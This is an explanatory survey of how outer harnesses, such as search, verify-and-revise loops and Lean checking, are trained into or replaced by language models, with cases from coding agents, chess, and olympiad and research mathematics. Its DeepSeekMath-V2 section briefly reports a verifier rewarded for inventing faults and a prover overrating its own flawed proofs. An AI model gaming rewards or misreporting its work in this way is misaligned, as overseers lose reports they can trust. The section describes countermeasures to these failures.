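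Developers who apply the recipe to language models must also choose whether to train the model on traces, which are written records of the harness's steps, or only on the final result. Both methods remove the outer procedure. Training on traces lets the model write out intermediate work, but a model that writes out a search still spends time searching when people use it. Training only on results requires the model to do without the harness's intermediate steps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) cites *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu, Weston and Kulikov, 2024) as an example of distilling a harness's output into a single pass.

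### Training on whole tool-using episodes

A coding agent may run sixty commands before it submits a fix, and tests can show only at the end whether the fix works. Reinforcement learning can use this result to train the model on the whole attempt. The model tries to fix the same bug several times with real tools, and each attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

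Suppose 3 of 10 attempts to fix a bug succeed. The average score is 0.3, so each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.7 and each failed one gets −0.3. The model can learn when to open files, edit code and run tests without a programmer fixing the order. But every command in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including useless ones. If all ten attempts fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from that bug.

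*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training often becomes unstable or collapses when episodes exceed dozens of steps. A model without suitable preparation may also use tools badly or repeat the same actions endlessly. To address this, the team first trained the model in a fixed workflow called Agentless, which divides a repair into finding the relevant file, editing the code and writing a test. Each step needs a single response, which is much easier to check and reward than an entire episode.

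Kimi-Dev started from a general 72-billion-parameter language model. It was trained further on about 150 billion tokens, many of them from real bug reports and code changes, and then to imitate another model's written reasoning about the workflow's steps. Reinforcement learning came last and covered only the editing step. A repair earned a reward if it passed the existing tests for the bug, and a new test earned one if it failed on the broken code and passed on the corrected code.

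Inside the workflow, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one repair and one test per bug. It solved 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and a rule selected the repair with the best test results. Yang and colleagues then trained the model to work as an agent, without the workflow's fixed order of steps, by having it imitate 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent solved 48.6% in a single attempt, which matched one run of the workflow but not the workflow with 40 candidates and selection.

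The skills learned from the fixed workflow carried over to agent work. The original 72-billion-parameter model needed all 5,016 agent runs to reach its best score, while the workflow-trained model reached the same level with about 100. In 1,500 attempts (three runs over 500 bugs), the agent based on the workflow-trained model had a correct repair 605 times when it first finished editing, before rerunning any tests, compared with 484 for the agent based on the original model. Further work added 113 successes for the first agent and 94 for the second, although these gains also include the effect of writing tests.

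Part of the old workflow remained in the free agent's prompt, which suggested five stages, from exploring the code to checking unusual cases, though no software enforced them. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model that could already work as an agent. Kimi-Dev used no reinforcement learning on whole episodes, so its results show that a fixed workflow can prepare a model for free agent work, but not that the model could have learned this work entirely from its own attempts. DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter model trained as an agent with reinforcement learning, scored 42.2% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. The two models differ in size and starting point, so comparing their scores doesn't show which training method is better.

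### A chess network without search

Chess provides a more direct test of whether a network can replace a strong search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16. They used about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games played by humans on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds judging each legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor.

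The largest transformer had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a possible move, it estimated the chance of winning after that move by assigning probabilities to 128 ranges between 0% and 100%. To play, the program ran the network once for each legal move and chose the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without looking at the opponent's replies. Since new games soon reach positions not in the training data, the network could not play well by memorising Stockfish's answers.

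In blitz, a fast form of chess, the program achieved a Lichess rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament to rate the program, its teacher and several other systems on the same scale. One of those systems was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
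|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |

The transformer was rated 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, so it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 points lower. Puzzles test whether a player finds a particular winning sequence, but in a full game, occasional errors and poor play in winning positions also hurt the result.

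Ruoss and colleagues describe both of these weaknesses. A chess master who examined the games found occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because its training gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or ten. It could switch aimlessly between winning plans and sometimes let the opponent draw. For games on Lichess, the researchers added a rule that consulted Stockfish when the network rated its five best moves above 99%. If Stockfish also rated those moves as winning, the program played Stockfish's choice. The program that earned the grandmaster rating therefore used a search engine in some won positions.

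The network's input also left out earlier positions in the game, which matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. Another added rule checked whether the next move would lead to a third occurrence, but it couldn't help avoid one further ahead.

Making the network larger and adding data both improved its play, but so did other design choices. In tests with a smaller version, 16 layers worked better than 8, while 32 brought no further gain. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) used the same setup with a training target that spread some probability to neighbouring ranges, so that near misses were penalized less than large errors. This change closed the gap with AlphaZero, running 400 simulations, on puzzles. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) designed a transformer specifically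 for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, these adaptations allowed versions of similar size to outperform their own network with less computation. Human design of the network could therefore make up for some of the missing search.

These networks play only chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning about moves in words. The fact that a specialised network has absorbed much of a search doesn't imply that a general model has done so.

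Unlike expert iteration, this experiment had only one round. Nobody put the trained transformer back inside Stockfish to produce better labels, and Ruoss and colleagues thought a network trained this way was unlikely to surpass its teacher by much. They could not say whether a larger network would close the remaining gap or a different design was needed.

### Training a model on its own harness

Gai and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can absorb a harness built around it. Their teacher is the base model running inside the harness. Their student is a model trained on the teacher's traces, and it works alone at test time. In the main experiments the student is the same size as the base model, so any advantage it has over the base model must come from what it learned from the harness.

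The first task was to write valid sequences of 64 brackets of four kinds, where every opening bracket needed a matching closing bracket in the right order, as in "( [ ] )". The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, here on a 5 × 5 grid with at most three walls. Both tasks had a familiar and an unfamiliar test set. The unfamiliar bracket sequences used the four kinds with different frequencies, and the unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

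All the models in these experiments were transformers with two layers and 0.68 million parameters. On both tasks, one harness let the model backtrack. After each proposed step, a verifier estimated the chance V that the base model would complete a valid answer from there. The harness undid the step with probability 1 − V(after)/V(before) or a small minimum probability, whichever was higher. If a Sokoban move reduced V from 0.8 to 0.2, the harness would undo it with probability 0.75.

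Another harness, for Sokoban only, used A* search, which keeps a list of board states and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves so far and estimated distance to the goal. The base model narrowed the search by picking the two most promising moves from each state. With this harness, the teacher solved 99% of familiar and 98% of unfamiliar puzzles.

Students trained from random weights on traces alone performed worse than the base model. Students that started as copies of the base model and trained on a mixture of traces and ordinary solutions performed about as well as the base model, well below the teacher. Gai and colleagues could not close the gap with the teacher by varying the proportion of ordinary solutions from 0% to 100%, the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, or the length of training. Using traces from unfamiliar puzzles or writing the traces in several different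 ways did not close it either.

Search might not explain the whole gap. The backtracking teacher could consult a verifier, and the A* program kept exact track of the board. The student had neither at test time, so it had to replace both as well as the search procedure.

Larger students did better. In Sokoban, the largest students trained on backtracking traces surpassed the teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A*, no student of any size matched the teacher, although the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13.

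A simpler harness was easier to absorb, but only on familiar problems. For the bracket task, Gai and colleagues tried a rule that deleted the last four symbols whenever a verifier found an error. The student learned to signal its own errors, and a program then deleted the symbols.

| Bracket task | Familiar sequences | Unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Base model with the rule and a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |
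| Best student setting for familiar sequences | 97.0% | 67.7% |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the student matched the teacher's accuracy on familiar sequences, where the base model had little room to improve. On unfamiliar sequences, it gained less than three of the 22 points that the rule and perfect verifier had added.

Another experiment tested longer written reasoning on arithmetic problems with 20 operations. A three-layer transformer learned to write only the first part of the solution before giving its answer. With a harness that sampled 16 candidates for each step and checked them against the correct solution, accuracy was high however many steps the model had learned to write. Without the harness, accuracy rose with the number of steps and increased sharply between 18 and 19, where it matched the accuracy with the harness. This supports the idea that a model needs enough room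 to write out its work. But the model trained on correct solutions rather than the harness's traces, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned a search by imitation.

### Why a fixed network may be unable to copy a graph search

Gai and colleagues argue that training may fail because the student cannot represent the harness's computation at all. Their example is directed graph reachability, the task of deciding whether any route leads from a starting junction to a destination, given a complete map of one-way streets.

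Checking whether a street goes directly from one junction to another is easy, because it takes one table lookup. To find out whether a route exists, a harness can use the model only for these individual checks and keep track of the visited junctions itself. It marks the starting junction as visited, uses the model to check which junctions can be reached directly from there, marks those, and continues from them until it finds no new ones. For a map with 1,000 junctions, this takes at most a million checks and a few thousand bits of memory.

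A student without the harness has to process the whole map in a fixed number of layers. A route with more streets than the student has layers does not by itself prove that the student will fail, because one layer can combine information about many streets at once. The proof uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. The first, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a size at most polynomial in the size of the input. The gates in these circuits compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such circuits can do everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do.

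NL is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it can guess the right next step. Reachability is one of the hardest problems in NL, because a very shallow circuit can turn any other problem in the class into a map where the junctions are the computer's possible states and the streets are its possible steps. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve reachability on every map, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe it does not, but nobody has proved this.

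Letting the student write a short chain of reasoning first does not help if the chain grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For example, describing a map of 1,000 junctions takes about a million bits, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are only about a million possible chains of 20 symbols, and a larger circuit could check all of them at once with only two extra layers. The same argument applies to any fixed alphabet.

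The result therefore depends on these assumptions:

- NL is not contained in TC⁰.
- The student's number of layers stays fixed as maps get larger, its size grows at most polynomially, and its numerical precision is limited.
- Its written reasoning grows at most logarithmically with the size of the input.
- It has to give the right answer on every map, including the hardest.

The theorem does not rule out a student that succeeds on most maps, or on all maps up to a certain size. For example, a large enough network could solve every 5 × 5 Sokoban puzzle. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that adding parameters will eventually be enough for all maps, because it applies to any network of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers. To escape the limit, the student needs more layers or longer reasoning as the maps grow. On problems of limited size, however, the experiments with larger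 students show that extra parameters can help a network learn a computation that a smaller one failed to learn.

### The competition-mathematics result

The last main experiment used the pretrained language model Qwen3-1.7B with its optional long-reasoning mode off. By itself, the model solved about 31% of 500 competition problems. The harness, called Branching, organised calls to the model as a tree. Calls at the ends of the branches each proposed a solution, and calls higher up read the solutions below them and wrote new ones. With four branches at each point and three levels below the top, the tree needed 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls, and the model solved 43.6% of the problems.

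Gai and colleagues took successful runs on a separate set of 1,500 problems, turned them into long transcripts, and trained the same model to write a whole transcript in one go. With small trees, this student recovered most of the harness's gain. With larger trees, the teacher kept improving, but the student levelled off near 36% and collapsed when the tree had three levels. Training more of the student's weights made little difference, but increasing its size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made it outperform the teacher.

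This fits the idea that the smaller model lacked capacity, but it does not show that the larger one absorbed the harness, because Gai and colleagues give no score for the 4-billion-parameter model before it trained on the transcripts. If it could already solve 44% of the problems alone, it may have learned nothing from them.

The method could also have underestimated what a student can learn. It used one round of imitation, whereas expert iteration generates new examples as the student improves. Reinforcement learning would let a student practise and find a different way to the same result. The students' failures therefore show the limits of one kind of training at the sizes tested. The theorem covers any training method, but only under its stated assumptions.

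Later models may therefore not need a harness that could not be trained into the model it was built for. A larger model may have room for the computation, and one that reasons for longer may write out the search in its reasoning, but the length of that reasoning is limited in practice. Gai and colleagues also tried Branching with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in olympiad proofs. Trees with five to seven calls brought no clear improvement. A tree with 40 calls clearly improved results, but its complete trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's 262,000-token context window. To absorb this harness, a student model would have to find a shorter way to do the same work.

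## Formal languages in olympiad mathematics

A formal language can serve two purposes in an AI system for mathematics. It can help the system find a proof, because a computer checks each attempted step and the search can immediately discard invalid ones. It can also certify the finished proof, so that nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad entry relied on formal languages for both purposes, but its 2025 entry used them for neither.

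### The 2024 pipeline

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports that experts translated the five problems outside geometry into the formal language Lean as soon as the competition released them. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property, and a Lean statement has to contain the answer before anyone can prove it. A general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, therefore proposed hundreds of candidate answers, using Python and a set of hand-written examples. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong candidates and kept the right ones for a full proof attempt.

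AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean. Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a command called a tactic changes this state. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than a given number n, a useful tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This leaves two goals, proving that p is prime and that p is larger than n. AlphaProof's network reads the current state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero tries the suggestions in Lean and discards those that Lean rejects. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search tries the part that looks hardest first.

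AlphaProof's network had learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, and then from its own attempts to prove or disprove some 80 million formal statements, often several Gemini translations of the same problem. A mistranslation did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it, but in the competition it would have led to a proof of the wrong statement. The automatic translator got only 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems right on its first attempt, which helps explain why experts translated the competition problems by hand.

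AlphaProof could not solve the competition problems by search alone. For each problem, Gemini and a set of programs generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these for two to three days until it proved the original. Hubert and colleagues report that, on a collection of past olympiad problems without geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with a short search, 44% with a long one, and 58% with extensive training on variants.

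Like AlphaGo Zero's network, AlphaProof's also needed less search as its main training went on. The final version solved about 30% of the past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more. But the long search and the training on variants still helped a lot, so the network had absorbed only some of the work of finding proofs.

Geometry needed a separate system because Lean's library did not cover olympiad-style geometry well. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts about a figure from known ones by fixed rules. These rules are often not enough to reach a proof without adding a point or line to the figure, and the language model suggested these additions. In the 2024 problem, which asked for a proof that two angles add to 180°, it placed a new point E so that angle AEB was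 a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles from which the proof followed. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 finished 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

Together the two systems earned full marks on four problems, for 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### What replaced each part in 2025

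The 2025 version of Gemini scored 35 points using Deep Think, a mode that explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before answering. The olympiad's coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as the students' work, but Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the system or the process that produced the solutions.

| Job | 2024 system | 2025 Gemini |
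|---|---|---|
| Getting the problem into the solver | Experts translated it | The model read the printed text |
| Proposing an answer to prove | A separate language model, with AlphaProof discarding wrong guesses | The same model that wrote the proof |
| Finding the proof | Tree search in Lean; symbolic engine for geometry | Written reasoning along several lines at once |
| Adapting to a hard problem | Days of training on variants | No extra training during the contest |
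| Checking the steps | Lean and the symbolic engine | No formal check; people marked the result |
| Human material for training | Lean proofs, expert translations, examples of variants | Theorem-proving data, curated solutions |
| Advice on the contest | None in the prover itself | General hints in the instructions |

Gemini still required a good deal of human work in 2025. Its developers trained it with new reinforcement learning methods on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and Luong and Lockhart thank about 50 experts for data and evaluations. Some of the human effort had therefore moved from translating the contest problems to preparing the model beforehand.

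The curated solutions and hints may have made no difference. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that the DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without either reaches the same score. His statement is not a published experiment. If he is right, this model did not need the solutions and hints, though they might have helped an earlier one.

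OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model that it had not built for the olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the team had done "very little IMO-specific work". Alexander Wei, who led the project, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model reasons.

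OpenAI's result had weaker outside checks than Google DeepMind's, because three former olympiad medallists marked the proofs for the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* mentions hints that several agents worked together, but OpenAI did not disclose the design. Luong and Lockhart do not explain what coordinates Gemini's parallel lines of reasoning either. In both cases, some control flow that outsiders would take to be part of the model may be a harness running in the developer's own service.

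### One lineage or two

AlphaProof's network was a specialised transformer with 3 billion parameters that wrote Lean tactics, while Deep Think, the 2025 system, was a version of a general language model. Nothing published shows that one learned from the other. The change from AlphaProof to Deep Think differs from AlphaGo Zero's training, in which a network learned to imitate its own search.

Google DeepMind was already working on both approaches in 2024. In its announcement of the silver-medal result, the company said it had also tested that year's problems on a Gemini-based system that needed no formal translation. It said the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. Thang Luong led the teams behind that system and AlphaGeometry 2, and later led the 2025 effort. Edward Lockhart, who coordinated the 2025 effort with him, co-wrote the AlphaProof paper.

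The two approaches therefore shared people, a laboratory and probably ideas. They may also have shared data, since the theorem-proving material used to train Gemini could include proofs that AlphaProof had found, but Luong and Lockhart do not describe its origin. On the public evidence, a second method overtook the first. Forecasters can count this as a case where a later model did the job without the hand-built part. It is weaker evidence that training a model on a particular harness's output will work, because Gemini is not known to have been trained on AlphaProof's output.

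The two systems also attempted different problems, since the olympiad sets new ones each year. Google DeepMind did not publish a score for Deep Think on the 2024 problems or for AlphaProof on the 2025 problems. The seven-point difference between their scores is worth one problem, so it is weak evidence that the newer method was better at finding proofs. The absence of translators and the shorter time are much clearer improvements.

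### An ordinary model in a verify-and-revise loop

Huang and Yang (2025), working outside the large laboratories, reached a similar result with publicly available models. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they placed an unmodified language model in a loop of prompts. The model first writes a solution and improves it. A second prompt then has the same model act as a strict olympiad marker, listing faults without repairing them and separating critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. The model may review this list and delete mistaken complaints before revising the solution. The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times, and the procedure can start again if no solution passes.

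With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, the loop solved five of the six 2025 problems. MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent competitions, had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. For that test, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and selected the one it ranked highest.

The comparison exaggerates what checking contributes. Huang and Yang did not give both sides the same amount of computation, and they ran the loop as often as needed to get a solution. They explain that Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always used them up on the first attempt. Each further call gave it more tokens to reason with, so the loop extended the model's reasoning as well as checking it. They also offer only their published proofs as evidence for the olympiad score, with no marks from outside graders.

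A second contest provides better evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released the code. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% inside the loop. These scores would have ranked 92nd and 3rd among 434 human participants.

In the first experiments, this harness's prompt included hints to use induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still got correct solutions, though this took more computation. The model was the same, so this is not absorption by a better model. The loop could make up for the missing hints with more attempts.

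Deep Think builds on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained about as much from a hand-written loop as from Deep Think's extra training and parallel reasoning. A formal language was therefore not the only way to make an unreliable prover useful in 2025, but an ordinary model still needed something beyond a single call. In the loop, instructions for a grader replaced Lean. These are much easier to write than a formal proof system, but they don't guarantee that a proof is correct.

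### Training the model to check its own proofs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to build proof grading into the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in the usual way of training models for mathematics, which is to reward correct final answers. This is easy to do, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. Models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious faults.

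The team first trained a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed, and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But this also rewarded a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 and invented the faults it listed. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's criticisms too, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real. After the team added the meta-verifier's judgement to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the mathematicians' proof scores as accurately as before.

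Shao and colleagues then trained the model that writes proofs. When they only asked it to assess its own work, it tended to rate a proof as correct even where the verifier easily found mistakes. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. The table applies their formula to four cases, assuming that the answer has the required format and that any faults the model lists are real.

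| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot solve a problem does better by admitting it than by claiming success. Its best strategy is to fix as many faults as it can before answering.

People were essential at the start of this process, but in the last two rounds of training the team replaced human scores with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier. A proof received a low score if enough checks confirmed a fault and full marks if none did. Shao and colleagues report that these scores agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. The human work had produced a reusable checker, whereas in 2024 experts had to make a new translation for every contest problem.

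DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. It also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked both sets of proofs. One model now wrote and checked the proofs, but for these results it still ran inside a large outer loop. The loop began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof, or 4,096 checks per problem before the first revision. In each of up to 16 rounds, it then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its checks, and the model wrote a revised proof for each pair.

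The outer loop still improved the proofs substantially. In a smaller test on problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, proof quality rose as the model got more chances to revise. Shao and colleagues explain that the model often recognised that its proof was invalid but could not fix it within 128,000 tokens. Although the skill of checking had moved into the weights, the model still relied on the outer loop for repetition, selection among candidates and storage of earlier attempts.

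### Formal provers and the 2026 olympiad

Formal provers kept improving after language models began to write good proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, a ByteDance system that works in Lean, also solved five of the six 2025 problems. Systems could therefore reach a gold-level number of solutions that year with or without a formal language.

The newer provers use Lean differently from AlphaProof. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Justin Asher wrote that research groups had earlier trained systems by tree search on large sets of translated problems, much as AlphaZero learned Go, but were now teaching language models to write Lean code in a way closer to how people do mathematics. Shao and colleagues attribute the progress of Seed-Prover and DeepSeek's own Lean prover to better reasoning in ordinary language, which guides the formal proof and produces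 more valid proofs for the same computation. The general model therefore did more of the search for ideas even inside formal systems, while Lean still checked each result.

Two companies claimed perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, Huawei with its system Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu with its model dots-note-3.0 (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, The Straits Times, 2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had a fixed time to respond, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human intervention. Seven of the 666 students achieved full marks.

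Other perfect scores from that year are less well supported. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported 42 points for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that he ran this test himself and that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. Such a marker may accept a convincing but faulty proof, and a single mistake of this kind would make a perfect score wrong.

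The companies disclosed little about their methods in public statements. Xiaohongshu described its entry as a large language model, and Huawei described its own only as an AI system with broad problem-solving abilities. Neither description makes clear whether a formal checker or a revise-and-select loop helped produce the answers. The official scores show that AI systems can now solve a full olympiad paper without human help during the test, but not how much of the work a model did alone.

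### Lean proofs in research mathematics

Research mathematics has no panel with a marking scheme ready, as an olympiad does. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers the company's attempts at ten research-level problems in February, notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. When OpenAI later published larger sets of results, it used Lean for part of that review.

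The first set appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results. The company says each one resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quartz reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The files contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. Experts who read the accompanying 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without proper citation. A Lean check cannot detect missing citations, because it only tests whether a conclusion follows.

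In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to the company, developing the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Formalisation came mainly after the model had found an argument, whereas in AlphaProof experts first wrote the statement in Lean and the search then took place inside Lean.

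A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Citing Scientific American, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas a large swarm of agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure, a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture.

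If this account is accurate, the system found research-level proofs with much less visible harness than the 2024 pipeline used for school problems. Outsiders cannot test the account yet, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single agents and single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

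About 42% of the main results in the release had formal proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts with spotting the error.

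Independent review has covered little of the material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been verified in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those without a Lean check. The mathematician Alex Townsend argued that OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI has not endorsed the findings.

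A reliable check matters more for open problems than at an olympiad because most attempts at open problems fail. To use invented figures, suppose a model writes 4,000 proofs, of which 400 are correct, and a checker accepts all the correct ones and 5% of the rest. It would accept 180 faulty proofs, so 31% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If 3,600 of the proofs were correct instead, the same checker would accept only 20 faulty ones, about half a percent of the total accepted. A trained marker that is good enough for competition problems can therefore be inadequate for research, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate.

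### Finding proofs and certifying them

Language models have replaced Lean and the symbolic engine for finding proofs of olympiad problems. No published experiment gave the 2025 Gemini access to Lean, so it is unknown whether restoring it would have improved the results further. If the systems with perfect scores in 2026 worked without Lean, adding it could not have raised their scores, but the companies have not established that they did. Harder problems, where a model's drafts contain more mistakes, would be a better test of whether Lean still helps.

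This absorption covers only the use of a formal language. The verify-and-revise loop and DeepSeek's pool of candidate proofs are also harnesses outside the model, and each raised the number of correct proofs. They are less specific to mathematics than the 2024 parts. Nearly the same loop could check a legal argument or a computer program if the model could judge those well.

Models have not absorbed the job of certifying proofs. They have learned to imitate a human marker, and they catch many errors, but a proof that passes 64 checks by a model can still be wrong if a weakness in the model makes every check miss the same error. Lean's guarantee comes from a small program that checks proofs the same way whoever wrote them. Training a better model cannot reproduce that independence, because the user would still have to trust the model.

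Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a person who understands the original problem still has to confirm that the two mean the same thing. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who chooses natural numbers where the problem needs integers may end up with a statement that is easier to prove or false. Models can now do more of the translating, but Lean's check would not catch a wrong translation. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes about the October release that a Lean check also cannot establish that a result is new or important.

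## Prompts and workflows dropped as language models improved

A human-built harness component can be as small as a single sentence in a prompt. The best-measured example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps help because the model produces text piece by piece, using everything it has already written as input for the next piece.

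### Step-by-step prompting

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They placed a few problems with worked solutions before the new question, and the model imitated the pattern. Their experiments suggested that this helps most when the task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and increasing model size alone does little to improve results. In arithmetic, the largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM.

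Users of this method had to write new examples for each kind of task. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues tried adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this sentence improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than task-specific examples.

Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning steps without being told to. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do the same through large-scale reinforcement learning. Many ordinary models had also learned to write out steps because their training data contained many worked solutions.

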